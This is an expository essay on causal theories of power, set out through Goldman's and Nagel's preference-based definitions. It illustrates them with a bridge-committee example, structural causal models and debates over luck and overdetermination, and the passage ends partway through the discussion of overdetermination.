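# Power as the causal dependence of outcomes on what an agent wants

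## What it means for an outcome to depend on what someone wants

Causal theories of power in political philosophy and the social sciences hold that to have power is to be a cause of a certain kind. In one family of these theories, that cause is what the agent wants. On this view, a person, group or state has power over an outcome when the outcome depends causally on its preferences, so that different preferences would have led to a different outcome. Philosophers and political scientists developed this idea in the 1970s. Game theorists have since expressed it in formulas, and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers apply closely related tests to artificial agents.

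A committee of three decides by majority whether a town should build a bridge. A and B want the bridge, C does not, and all three vote as they wish, so the committee approves it by two votes to one. If A had not wanted the bridge, only B would have voted for it, and the committee would have rejected it. If C had wanted the bridge, the vote would have been three to nothing, and the committee would still have approved it. So the decision depended on what A wanted (and, by the same reasoning, on what B wanted), but not on what C wanted.

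The *outcome* is the event, decision or state of affairs over which somebody claims power, here the committee's yes. A *preference* is what an agent wants about that outcome. Theorists treat it as a variable, meaning that A, who wants yes, could have wanted no. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can observe the meeting in which A wanted no, so a counterfactual about it has to rest on knowing the majority rule and how the other two would have voted.

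C has the same vote as A but no power over this particular decision, given what the other members wanted. Before anyone's wishes are known, the three members have equal power. If each is as likely to want yes as no, independently of the others, then any one member's wish decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree, which is half the time. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, the economists Napel and Widgrén (2004) call influence on a particular decision *ex post* power, and average it over the situations that might arise to get *ex ante* power.

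A also has power over what happens without getting anyone else to do anything, so power over outcomes need not involve power over people. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions of power and showed that this distinction affects who counts as powerful. He imagined three participants with equal chances to influence the outcome and no chance to influence one another. Under the voting index of the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, each holds a third of the power. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), had defined power as getting someone to do what he would not otherwise do. Under that definition, none of the three participants has any power.

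### Agreement without dependence

An outcome can match what someone wants without depending on it. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed the credit. A policeman at an intersection orders cars to turn that would have gone straight ahead, and they turn. The traffic matches the order in both cases, but only the policeman changes what the drivers do. Dahl recognised this as the difference between association and cause, but deliberately avoided the philosophical problems that come with the word "cause". Later writers in this tradition used the word despite those problems.

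Napel and Widgrén give a subtler example. The leader of a group of boys proposes what to do each afternoon, and the others accept or reject his proposal by majority vote. His little brother may come along but has no say. Because the brothers have similar tastes, the afternoons suit the little brother better, on average, than they suit the boys who vote. This is a counterexample to an earlier index, which scored players by how close outcomes are to their wishes and would therefore rank the little brother above the voters.

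### The committee as a causal model

A *structural causal model* makes the difference precise. It consists of a set of variables and, for each one, an equation that calculates its value from the values of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes causation between particular events (the drought caused the famine) from influence between variables (how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows). Claims about power in the present sense are claims about influence between variables, such as the claim that what A wants influences what the committee decides.

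Let W be A's preference, V her vote and O the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The chain runs from preference to action to outcome:

- W = u, where u stands for whatever made A want what she wants
- V = W, since she votes as she wishes
- O = 1 if V + b + c ≥ 2, and otherwise O = 0, where b and c are the votes of B and C

In the actual meeting, u = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. So W = 1, V = 1, there are 2 yes votes, and O = 1. Each equation runs only from cause to effect. V = W therefore can't be rewritten as W = V, as it could in ordinary algebra, because forcing A to vote a certain way would not change what she wants.

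An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. The modeller strikes out that variable's own equation, puts the chosen value in its place and leaves all the other equations alone. To ask what would have happened had A wanted no, replace W = u with W = 0, an operation that causal modellers write as do(W = 0):

- W = 0
- V = W = 0
- V + b + c = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is less than 2, so O = 0

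The outcome was 1 and would have been 0 had A wanted otherwise, so it depended on A's preference. The intervention leaves u at 1. An engineer's report may have persuaded both A and B that the town needed a bridge. Changing A's wish doesn't change the report, so B still votes yes.

In the model, the little brother's wishes can likewise be good evidence about the outcome without affecting it. In a simplified version of the story, a shared upbringing fixes both boys' tastes, and the group always does what the elder one wants. Anyone who learns that the younger boy would like football can infer that his brother would too, and can predict that the group will spend the afternoon on football. But an intervention that switched the younger boy's taste from football to the cinema would not change the upbringing, the elder brother's taste or what the group does.

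An intervention leaves the other variables' equations unchanged, but their values may change. Suppose that C always votes against A, so that c = 1 − V. The recorded votes are the same as before, with A and B voting yes and C voting no. Now set W = 0. A votes no, C switches to yes, the yes votes come to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and the town still gets its bridge. A has therefore lost her power over the decision, although the minutes of the meeting are the same. One cannot tell from the minutes alone who had power, because that depends on how people would have responded, which one has to know or estimate.

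### Varying resources, actions or preferences

A theorist can choose which part of the same chain to vary. Many writers on power focus on an earlier part, the agent's resources, such as votes, money, soldiers or the right to veto. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) examines one such account, by Keith Dowding, who traces a person's or group's social power to what it can offer or withhold when it bargains with others. In international relations, Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, put power into a single formula. He added scores for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplied the sum by a score for strategy and will. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5.

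Baldwin objected in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that nothing is a power resource until one specifies who is trying to get whom to do what, since an asset in one setting may be a liability in another. He remarks that threatening voters with nuclear attack guarantees defeat in a mayoral election in New Haven. He says that a strong state that fails to get its way "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", whereas analysts like to say that it played good cards badly. Counting resources would also miss the difference between A and C, who have one vote each.

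Dahl varied the agent's actions instead. He measured power as the probability that someone does a thing if the agent acts, minus the probability that he does it if the agent does not. Suppose a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and the chance stays the same if Dahl politely asks him to read it. The request then has no power over Jones's reading. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, the threat has a power of 0.98. This measure is effectively causal, though Dahl did not call it that. The standard voting indices use a similar idea, counting how often a coalition would lose if a given member left it.

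In the model of A's vote, varying the action means replacing do(W = 0) with do(V = 0). Both interventions make the outcome 0, but under do(W = 0) A no longer wants the bridge and votes accordingly, whereas under do(V = 0) she still wants it and votes against it, by mistake or out of perversity. Napel and Widgrén argue more generally that if a player's action is the best one given his wishes, changing only the action measures the good or harm he could do by acting irrationally. They prefer to ask, "If a player wanted to, could he alter the outcome of collective decision-making?"

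Varying someone's actions often gives the same answer as varying their preferences. Napel and Widgrén observe that this is so when one looks for the largest change a player could cause, provided that each action could be the one the player likes best. But an outcome can also depend on what someone does and not on what they want. Dahl describes a corporation whose president announces policies that his top officials promptly carry out, until it emerges that the head of sales had proposed every one of them to him beforehand. Dahl uses the example to show why it matters who moved first, but it also shows that if the president passes on whatever the sales department sends him, the company's policy depends on his announcements and not on his wishes. An outcome can also depend on what someone wants when they do nothing. If a minister drops a bill because she is sure that the prime minister would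 hate it, the bill's fate depends on what he wants, even though he has not acted and may never have heard of it.

Researchers disagree about whether preferences belong in the analysis. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue that power is a generic ability to affect outcomes and lies wholly in the game form, meaning the rules, the actions open to each player and the results of those actions. Adding the players' preferences turns a game form into a game. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that strategic players act on what they know or suspect about one another's preferences, so a player's power cannot lie in the available strategies alone.

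Braham and Holler's view suits drafting a constitution, when nobody knows what future members will want. Napel and Widgrén themselves granted in 2004 that a fair allocation of votes in the EU's Council of Ministers should ignore countries' special interests. The view seems much less suited to asking who made the difference to a past decision. A and C differ on that question, and only because of who wanted what. Goldman, Nagel and their successors vary the preference, and this report follows their approach.

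### From social philosophy to AI

Baldwin names Herbert Simon, James March, Dahl and Jack Nagel among those who developed the idea of power as a type of causation from the 1950s on. In the 1970s, work on this idea turned to preferences. The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) to supply a comprehensive framework for posing precise questions about power, such as whether a "power elite" dominates a country, because he thought none existed. He followed it with an article on the measurement of power in 1974. Nagel, a political scientist, made the causal link between preferences and outcomes central to *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975). Baldwin reports that Nagel found a causal conception attractive because it fits intuitive notions of power, is less likely to end in tautology, and lets researchers use methods developed for causal questions in general.

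In the title of a 1980 article, the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund quote his definition of luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. A theory of power has to distinguish luck from influence.

Formulas for games came later. In 2004, Napel and Widgrén proposed comparing the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have resulted if the player had acted differently or wanted something else. Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, credit them with introducing the idea of measuring power by shifts in preferences. This is fair within game theory, but Goldman and Nagel had tied power to preferences some thirty years earlier.

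Görlach and Motz start with an alliance of a hawkish, a dovish and a moderate country that settles on the moderate country's policy. The moderate country may have dominated the other two, or the policy may be a compromise between them, and the agreement alone is not enough to tell which. They therefore make the moderate country hawkish or dovish in the model and see whether the policy changes accordingly.

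Since 2019, AI researchers have studied similar questions using causal influence diagrams, which add an agent's decision and its utility to an ordinary causal graph. They use these diagrams to work out which variables an AI system has reason to respond to or control.

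## Stating a claim of power: the definitions of Goldman and Nagel

If power is a kind of causation, "the prime minister has power" is incomplete, because a cause has to be the cause of something. Nagel remarks in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* that "X has power" may seem sensible but "X causes" is nonsense, and Baldwin quotes him with approval in *Power and International Relations*. Political scientists usually complete the claim by naming the people affected (the *domain*) and the part of their behaviour affected (the *scope*). The claim can cover a class of outcomes rather than a single event, and Nagel lets that class be narrow or wide, depending on the researcher's purpose.

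When the cause is a preference, a complete claim of power has to specify the agent, the issue, the range of preferences considered, the time and the background conditions. For the bridge committee, a complete claim would be that at the moment of voting, with B voting yes and C voting no, A has power over whether the committee approves the bridge, where the preferences considered are her wanting it and her not wanting it. Changing any part can make the claim false.

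An *issue* is a question that events will settle, and its possible answers are the outcomes. Whether an agent has power over an issue can depend on how the question is worded. A can settle whether the committee approves the bridge but not whether it does so unanimously, since C votes no whatever A wants.

The range of preferences compared matters just as much. Suppose a mayor sets the local sales tax, but the national government cuts any rate above 3 per cent to 3. If she wanted 1, 2 or 3 per cent, she would get it, but if she wanted 8, she would get 3. So she has power over the rate, but a researcher who compared only the outcomes of her wanting 3 and her wanting 8 would find none.

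The philosopher Pablo Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, suggests that a claim of power specify both when the agent has the power and when the outcome occurs, which may be at the same time or later. C had no power over the bridge when the committee voted, but she may have had some a week earlier, if she could have changed B's mind.

A case that Abizadeh (2025) discusses in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, and traces to Goldman, also shows why background conditions matter. A farmer owns a machine that can make it rain on a dry day but cannot stop rain. On a dry day it rains if and only if she wants it to, but when rain is coming anyway, it rains whatever she wants. Her power over the weather therefore changes with the conditions, even though she and the machine stay the same.

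### Goldman's two conditionals

Goldman built his 1972 account on a pair of conditionals. An agent has power over whether an outcome O happens if both of these are true:

- if she wanted O, O would happen
- if she wanted O not to happen, O would not happen

A passes both tests, but C and the farmer on a rainy day pass only the first. If the first test were enough, everyone would have power over any outcome that suited them, even by luck.

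Wanting something does not usually bring it about by itself, so for the conditionals to be true, the agent normally needs an available act that would produce O and another, which may be doing nothing, that would prevent it. She also needs beliefs that lead her to choose the right act for what she wants. A woman who doesn't know the combination to a locked safe may be physically able to turn the dial in the sequence that would open it. But if she wanted the safe open, she would try other numbers and fail, so the first conditional is false. If she learned the combination, she would gain power over whether the safe opens, even though her physical abilities would be unchanged.

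One could also say that she had the power all along and lacked only the knowledge to use it. The better description depends on the purpose. Someone explaining why the safe stayed shut last night should hold her actual beliefs fixed. A guard deciding whether to leave her alone with the safe should ask what she would do if she found the combination on a slip of paper. Both descriptions are causal claims about preferences and outcomes, but they assume different background conditions.

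Goldman extended the account to groups by supposing that all members want the same thing. A group has power over an issue when O would happen if all its members wanted it and would not happen if they all wanted the opposite. Any two members of the bridge committee have this collective power, whatever the third wants. B and C therefore have it together, although C alone could not change the outcome at the actual meeting. So a person who cannot decide an issue alone may still have a share in deciding it by belonging to groups that can.

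Beliefs matter even more for groups. A thousand soldiers might easily depose a dictator if they all rose together, and they might all want to. But if each expects the others to stay in barracks, none of them moves, and the group conditional is false. A credible signal that the others would rise would make it true, which is one reason dictators take control of radio stations.

Goldman's question about the "power elite" is what policy would be if the elite's members all wanted something else, and answering it requires the group version. But a group can have collective power without using it. An elite whose members could impose any policy they agreed on may get very little if they never agree.

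Goldman returned to these ideas in *What Is Democracy (and What Is Its Raison D'Etre)?* (2015), where he connects democracy with equality of power but holds that a system can be democratic without perfect equality. He makes the notion of power more exact by distinguishing conditional from unconditional power, and direct from indirect power. For instance, C's power in the committee is conditional on A and B disagreeing.

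### Degrees of power and what it costs

The two conditionals only determine whether a person has power over an outcome, but people also say that one person has more power than another over the same outcome. In his 1974 article, *On the Measurement of Power*, Goldman argued that the degree of power depends partly on how much a person must sacrifice to obtain the outcome. Other things equal, someone who can obtain it with little sacrifice has more power over it than someone who must sacrifice a lot.

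Suppose two landowners could each stop a planned road, one by phoning her cousin on the council and the other by spending 200,000 dollars on a lawsuit. Each would stop the road if she wanted to badly enough, so in that sense both satisfy the conditionals. But a mild dislike of the road would be enough for the first landowner to call, while the second would have to hate it before she sued. This difference also clarifies what "if she wanted it" means, because a want may be too weak to be worth acting on. The more money or effort an outcome takes, the stronger the want has to be before the outcome follows from it.

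Judging someone's power requires considering each possible outcome, not only the one that is easier to get. Both landowners can get the road without giving anything up, by staying at home, but this gives neither of them any power. They differ in how much they would have to give up to change the outcome.

Baldwin lists cost beside *weight*, the probability that the attempt works, and both come in degrees. A state with a 30 per cent chance of achieving its aims in trade negotiations has less power, other things equal, than one with a 90 per cent chance. Gilabert's definition also allows for degrees, as when two players could both win a game but one is more likely to. The economist John Harsanyi had already made the cost of influence part of his account of power. Baldwin notes that the cost to the other side matters too, and some theorists see greater power in getting someone to do what is costly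 for that person. A low-cost method may rarely work when a high-cost one nearly always does, and there is no obvious way to convert between cost and probability. It seems better to report both than to combine them into one number.

### Nagel's route from acts to preferences

Before Nagel defined power in terms of preferences, he disagreed with Dahl, whose conditions for power included a positive action by the power holder and a demonstrable connection between him and the person he influences. In *Some questions about the concept of power*, Nagel (1968) objected that these conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information. He proposed modifying Harsanyi's extension of Dahl's concept to allow for both.

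The political scientist Carl Friedrich described anticipated reactions in 1937. As the encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* summarises the idea, B may comply with A's preferences because B expects a reward or punishment, even if A does nothing to demand it. A researcher who looks only for commands and requests will miss this kind of power. It will also be hard to find in a record of who proposed what, because often nobody proposed what A would have disliked.

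Nagel presented his analysis as relevant to both sides of a current dispute about method. In his study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl identified the powerful by asking who successfully initiated proposals in three areas of policy. His critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people may keep an issue from coming up. Nagel also stressed that influence runs in both directions, since the weaker party in a relationship affects what the stronger one does.

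Samuel and Zelditch (1986) write in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power* that Nagel made *subjective expected utility* central to his theory to explain anticipated reactions. An option's subjective expected utility is the sum of the values a person places on its possible results, each multiplied by the probability she gives that result. She chooses the option with the highest total.

A minister might drop a bill because she thinks the prime minister would hate it. Suppose passing the bill is worth 10 to her, losing her job is worth −50, and dropping the bill is worth 0. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he would hate the bill and dismiss her, introducing it is worth 10 − 0.6 × 50 = −20, so she drops it. If his known sympathies led her to put the chance at 10 per cent, introducing it would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5, and she would go ahead. The prime minister's preference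 affects her choice through her estimate of how he would react.

The first of those links can fail. Samuel and Zelditch write that expectations about power can come from direct experience of someone, reports from others, generalisations from similar people, or a tradition about such people. If the minister assumes that all prime ministers hate bills of this kind, the bill would die even if this one secretly liked it. Its fate would then depend on her beliefs about prime ministers and not on what he wants.

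Abizadeh describes a government that keeps corporate taxes low because it expects the owner of a giant corporation to move the business abroad if taxes rise. It infers what he wants from his position in the economy, not from anything he has done. If he privately came to favour higher taxes, the government would presumably keep them low until it learned that he had changed his mind. He may well still have power over the tax rate, but that power would depend on his ability to tell the government what he wants.

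### Nagel's definition

In 1975 Nagel defined a power relation, actual or potential, as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. The definition covers any way the preferences produce their effect, including an order, a bribe, a doctored report or a nervous minister's unspoken calculation. Nagel starts from preferences because others may comply without being asked, and an account that starts from acts would miss these cases, where compliance is most complete.

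The qualification "about an outcome" limits Nagel's definition to preferences about the outcome itself. Abizadeh mentions a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed because a thief sees it. The robbery depends on what the man does, and even on his wish to be generous, but not on his preference about being robbed, because he would have lost the wallet whether or not he minded losing it. So, under Nagel's definition, he has no power over the robbery, though he is among its causes.

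"Potential" covers agents who have no relevant wish, or have one and never act on it. Another of Abizadeh's characters is a devout tyrant who cares only about carrying out the directives of his religious adviser. His subjects' lives depend entirely on what he does, yet he has no preference about how they fare. Abizadeh thinks the tyrant exercises immense power over them, on the grounds that he at least favours the effectiveness of his own actions. Nagel's definition allows a simpler account, in which the tyrant's power over his subjects' welfare is potential. Their welfare does not result from any actual preference of his about it, but it would change if he came to care about it more than about obeying his adviser. This account leaves out the misery the tyrant causes while he doesn't care, which Abizadeh wants to include.

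Power over a person is a special case of power over outcomes, in which the outcome is something that person does. Abizadeh takes a similar position in *The Grammar of Social Power*, arguing that the power of agents is essentially a relation between an agent and an outcome. Baldwin counts beliefs, attitudes, preferences and emotions, as well as conduct, as things a person does. A threat that frightens B without changing her conduct gives A no power over whether she complies, though it may give him power over how frightened she is. Nagel's 1968 paper had already discussed this difference between Dahl's definition, which requires an effect on behaviour, and that of the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright, which does not.

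As Abizadeh reads them, Goldman and Nagel differ about whether power must operate through actions, and he lists Goldman among the theorists who think it must. Abizadeh's counterexample is a mafia godfather whose henchmen murder a police officer without telling him, because they know what he would want. In one version they fear his revenge. In another he is a figurehead with no capacity for revenge, and they serve him because their rivals would destroy the whole gang if he fell. In a third he is bedridden, and they serve him because they can no longer imagine doing anything else. If he had wanted the officer alive, the officer would have lived. Goldman's two conditionals, taken by themselves, are therefore true of the godfather, but the case does not fit the spirit of Goldman's account if they must be true because of acts the godfather could perform.

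The case also raises a small difficulty for Nagel. The godfather has never heard of the officer, so he has no preference about him. The henchmen act on his general aims and on what he would want if he knew the facts. This counts as actual power only if "preference" includes wants that follow from a person's aims but that he has never thought of.

### When the outcome goes the wrong way

The two definitions differ most clearly over direction. Abizadeh discusses an aspiring leader who orders her would-be subjects to march and meets with a loud refusal. She has caused the refusal, but she hasn't exercised power over them. Now suppose that they dislike her so much that they always do the opposite of what she wants. If she wants a march they stay at home, and if she wants them at home they march. Compare them with an obedient crowd and with one that will march whatever she wants:

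| Crowd | She wants a march | She wants no march | Goldman's conditionals | Nagel's causal relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | March | No march | Both true | Yes |
| Hostile | No march | March | Both false | Yes |
| Set on marching | March | March | Only the first true | No |

Whether the hostile crowd marches depends on what the leader wants, and Nagel's definition, read literally, requires only that dependence. Goldman's conditionals require *tracking*, which means that if the agent wanted a different outcome, that outcome would occur. Nagel had a practical reason to leave the direction of the effect open. He proposed to estimate power from data by path analysis, a statistical method in which an effect can be positive or negative. Dahl's earlier measure, a difference between two probabilities, would also give the leader a negative score if her order made a march less likely.

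Ordinary usage supports Goldman here, since we would not normally say that the leader has power over the hostile crowd. But she might learn to use their hostility. Write W = 1 if she wants a march, D = 1 if she orders one and M = 1 if they march. A crowd that does the opposite of what she orders follows the equation M = 1 − D. While she orders what she wants, D = W and so M = 1 − W. Once she understands how they react, she can order the opposite of what she wants. Then D = 1 − W, so M = 1 − (1 − W) = W, and the crowd now does what she wants. Abizadeh gives a comic version, in which a household spirit makes a master treat his slave well whenever he intends to treat her badly, until he catches on and starts intending to treat her well.

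The trick works only if the crowd reacts to her orders. If it can tell what she wants and reacts to that, then M = 1 − W whatever she says, and she can't get the outcome she wants. Dependence in the wrong direction can therefore be a source of power for someone who knows about it and controls a link in the causal chain. This seems a good reason to record such dependence, as Nagel's definition does, but not to call it power over the march until she can use it to get what she wants.

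### Gilabert and voluntary determination

On Gilabert's definition, an agent has power with respect to an outcome, in certain circumstances, to the extent that she can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The full version adds a subject of power, which may be a thing, another agent or the agent herself. The agent determines whether this subject exists or behaves in a way that produces the outcome. The word "whether" implies that she can both bring about the outcome and prevent it, much as Goldman's two conditionals do.

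Gilabert developed his definition in response to Rainer Forst, who restricts power to influence on other people's reasons. For Forst, a dictator has power over a dissident when he threatens him, but not when he simply shoots him. Gilabert replies that a threat to kill is frightening only because the person who makes it has the power to kill. His definition therefore includes physical force. It also includes power over things and over oneself, so someone with more willpower is to that extent more powerful.

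Gilabert also supplies fifteen questions to ask about any claim of power. They cover who holds it and over what, how much control there is and by what means, the history of the circumstances, and whether those circumstances ought to change. Many of the questions help to explain or judge a power relation rather than to state that it exists. One of his refinements seems too weak for stating that a power relation exists. Theorists often require that the outcome would not have occurred without the exercise of power. Gilabert notes that someone else might have brought it about anyway, so he requires only that it would not have come about in exactly the same way, when described in a way that mentions the agent's exercise of power. But practically anything anyone does meets that condition. C could meet it by joining the majority with a superfluous third vote for the bridge.

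Gilabert's definition also treats the godfather differently from Nagel's. Gilabert does not require choices to be conscious, but it is a stretch to say that the godfather voluntarily determines the death of an officer he has never heard of. Nagel requires only that the death depend on what the godfather wants.

### Is a definition with "can" in it circular?

Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, argues that the standard definitions are circular. Dahl's depends on what A *can* get B to do. The philosopher John Searle adds that A must be able to do it intentionally and with respect to a particular action. But "can" means "has the power to", so Parietti says the definitions amount to the claim that people have power if they have the power to get what they want from others.

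Gilabert's definition contains the same word, so it is open to the same complaint. It isn't obvious how damaging the complaint is. Parietti himself holds that power over people depends on a wider notion of power to do things. Defining the narrower notion in terms of the wider one is no more circular than defining a bachelor as an unmarried man without first defining "man". But it does leave the wider notion unexplained, which is what Parietti really objects to.

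Goldman's conditionals do better because they are about what *would* happen, not what the agent can do. The facts used in the calculation for A's vote, such as the majority rule and the other votes, are not about anyone's power. The word "can" could still return through the acts "open to" her, since these are acts she can perform. Another conditional can explain what makes an act open to her: she would perform it if she tried. For simple acts like raising a hand, this is a fact about her body, and the explanation can stop there. Nagel's "potential causal relation" needs a similar explanation, as a relation that would hold if the agent had the preference in question.

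Parietti also argues that a definition like Dahl's would fail even if it were not circular, because it would state when we may say that someone has power, not what power is. He thinks that power is a basic category of thought, like possibility and necessity, and that treating it as an observable thing misses this. Goldman and Nagel could accept that power is a matter of possibilities, since their conditionals are about events that may never happen. But they also wanted a claim that evidence could support or undermine, and for that one mostly needs to know the conditions under which the claim is true.

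### Someone who cannot want otherwise

The conditionals face a different problem when an agent could not have had the other preference. Suppose a judge who grew up in a strict sect has to decide whether a heretic goes to prison. The court will do as she says, but she is psychologically incapable of wanting to let a heretic go free. Goldman's second conditional is about what would happen if she did want that. Critics can object that the conditional is empty, because she could never want it. They can also object that it is misleading, because the heretic would go free if she wanted it, but she is as unable to free him as if a physical obstacle prevented it.

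The first complaint is easier to answer. An intervention on her preference replaces the equation for that preference and leaves the court's obedience unchanged. It does not require that her upbringing could have produced a different preference. A judge in her position could want mercy without contradiction, so the question of what the court would do if she wanted it has an answer.

The second complaint is partly right, because the judge lacks power over her own wants. But she still has power over the verdict, in the sense that it depends on what she wants. Both facts can matter to the heretic's lawyer, who should not waste his time pleading with her but has every reason to try to get the case moved to another judge. Abizadeh points out that it makes sense to shape the preferences of people who have power, and a reformer who wants fewer heretics in prison might begin with the education of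 future judges.

Gilabert would describe her differently. He counts power over oneself as part of power, so her inability to voluntarily determine whether the heretic goes free makes her less powerful. The disagreement is smaller than it looks if the claim specifies which preferences it covers. The verdict depends on her preference if the claim covers both wanting prison and wanting freedom. But she is capable of forming only one of these preferences, so if the claim is restricted to those she can form, the verdict cannot vary with what she wants.

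Blame is a separate matter, which Abizadeh ties to whether a person's attitudes respond to her own judgement about reasons, not to whether she chose those attitudes. If no reason could move the judge, she might have power over the heretic's fate without being a proper target of blame for it.

The case changes if the sect watches its judges and would replace any who showed signs of mercy with another believer before the verdict. If the judge wanted the heretic to go free, he would go to prison anyway. Goldman's second conditional is now false, and she has no power over the verdict. A judge who could change her mind would also have no power under these conditions, so her inability to want otherwise is not the reason she lacks it.

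## Ruling out luck, overdetermination and shaped desires

The first evidence of power is usually that somebody gets what they want, but people can get what they want without having any power. They may be lucky, or somebody else may have shaped their wishes to fit what they were going to get. We can also overlook power that exists. When several people want the same thing, changing one person's wish may make no difference to the outcome, even though each of them helped bring it about.

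### Luck and decisiveness

Suppose a shopkeeper wants the council to keep her street closed to cars. If she does nothing, there is a 70 per cent chance that it will, and if she campaigns, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Her *luck*, in Barry's sense of getting what she wants without trying, is 0.7. Lukes and Haglund also quote his term for the increase in that probability if she tries, *decisiveness*, which here is 0.1. Her *success* when she tries is the sum of the two:

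success = luck + decisiveness = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8

Over 100 decisions like this one, the shopkeeper would win about 80, but 70 of those would have gone her way anyway (assuming that her campaigns never backfire). A rival with luck of 0.2 and success of 0.6 would win only 60, but 40 of those wins would result from her own efforts. Measuring power by counting wins would rank the shopkeeper above the rival.

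Decisiveness on a single occasion isn't a good measure of power either. Someone whose luck is 0.95 can't have decisiveness above 0.05, however strong she is, because her chance of getting what she wants can't exceed 1. Barry argued that an actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome, so we have to consider how he would do if other people's preferences were less favourable. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get more of what it wants. On Barry's view, this makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

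Dowding defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people want. Your power, unlike your luck and decisiveness, therefore stays the same when other people change their minds.

Taken literally, the definition gives some power to people who have none. Suppose each member of the bridge committee is as likely to want yes as no, independently of the others. A member who wants the bridge gets it unless both of the others oppose it, so she scores 0.75. A townsman who wants the bridge but has no vote gets it half the time, so he scores 0.5. One can correct for this by subtracting the score each person would have with no influence. The townsman's score would still be 0.5, so he is left with 0. If a coin toss decided the member's vote, she would also get her way half the time, so her influence adds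 0.25. This is smaller than the 0.5 chance that her wish decides the outcome, because the coin would vote as she wanted half the time.

The words "without trying" cause more trouble, because what an agent wants can affect the outcome even if she does nothing. Suppose the council is afraid of the shopkeeper and guesses what she wants. If she wants the street closed, it stays closed 80 per cent of the time whether or not she campaigns. If she wanted the cars back, it would stay closed only 30 per cent of the time. On Barry's definitions her luck is 0.8 and her decisiveness is 0, yet changing her preference would lower the probability of closure by 50 percentage points. Lukes and Haglund object in general to requiring a positive action for power. They point out that being able to avoid acting can be a sign of power, and cite the United States' refusal under George W. Bush to ratify the Kyoto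 protocol on climate change.

For a claim about dependence on preferences, luck is better defined as success that would have come without any influence from the agent's preference, whether through her actions or in any other way. Even the original figures of 0.7 and 0.8 don't cover the case where the shopkeeper wants the opposite. If a campaign for cars would reduce the chance of closure to 0.6, reversing her preference would change that chance by 0.2. If such a campaign would achieve nothing, the change would be only 0.1.

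### Can luck be systematic?

Some groups get what they want year after year without doing anything to bring it about. Dowding calls this *systematic luck*, and says that it comes with certain positions in society. His main example is capitalists, who can keep what they have without intervening in politics because elections and short time horizons discourage governments from moving to a socialist economy. Property developers are another example, in towns where most residents also want growth. Dowding wanted to avoid what he called the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them from achieving their aims.

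He allowed that capitalists may be powerful as well as lucky. His test was whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests. If they can, they had power in reserve, and otherwise they were only lucky.

Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists influence governments just by running their businesses. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how capitalists behave, so politicians have to take capitalists' interests into account even when nobody lobbies for them. They argue that when outcomes match a group's interests for decades, chance alone can't plausibly explain it. They also object that calling the result luck makes it look like fate. Income distribution and welfare provision in Scandinavia differ from those in other capitalist countries, which they take to show that the amount of power capitalists have is partly a political choice.

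The two sides also disagree about why the powerless stay powerless. Dowding stresses *collective action problems*, in which people with a common interest fail to act on it together, and says these can arise without anyone deliberately causing them. Lukes and Haglund answer that the powerful often make these problems worse, whether or not they mean to. For example, American workers find it hard to form unions partly because the law does little to protect them from being fired for trying.

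Some of this is a dispute about the word "luck", which does seem a poor name for something so predictable. But part of it can be settled by asking what would happen if the developers wanted something else. Suppose the residents of a town want growth for their own reasons, and the council follows the residents. If the developers lost interest in growth, the council would still pursue it, so the developers are lucky. Now suppose the residents want growth because the developers own the local newspaper and have used it to praise growth for ten years. If the developers changed their minds today, next week's council vote would probably go the same way. If they had changed their minds ten years ago, the residents might now want something else, and so might the council. Judged only by their present wishes, the developers are lucky with respect to next week's vote, but ten years ago they had power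 over it. This supports Lukes and Haglund's complaint that Dowding's approach gives a snapshot and leaves out history.

The answer may also differ between a group and its members. If one investor stopped caring about profits, government policy would stay the same, but if all investors did, it might change a great deal. Dowding defended the idea of systematic luck against Barry in *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003) and returned to it in *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (2021).

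### When everyone wants the same thing

The same thing happens in the bridge committee if C comes to favor the bridge and all three members vote for it. If A alone had opposed it, the vote would have been two to one and the town would still have got its bridge. The same is true of B and C. The outcome is *overdetermined*, meaning there was more than enough to bring it about, so it doesn't depend on any one member's preference. But it would be strange to conclude that none of the members had any power over a decision they made themselves.

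A good solution has to distinguish A from the townsman without a vote. Like A, the townsman wanted the bridge and got it, and could have changed his mind without affecting the outcome.

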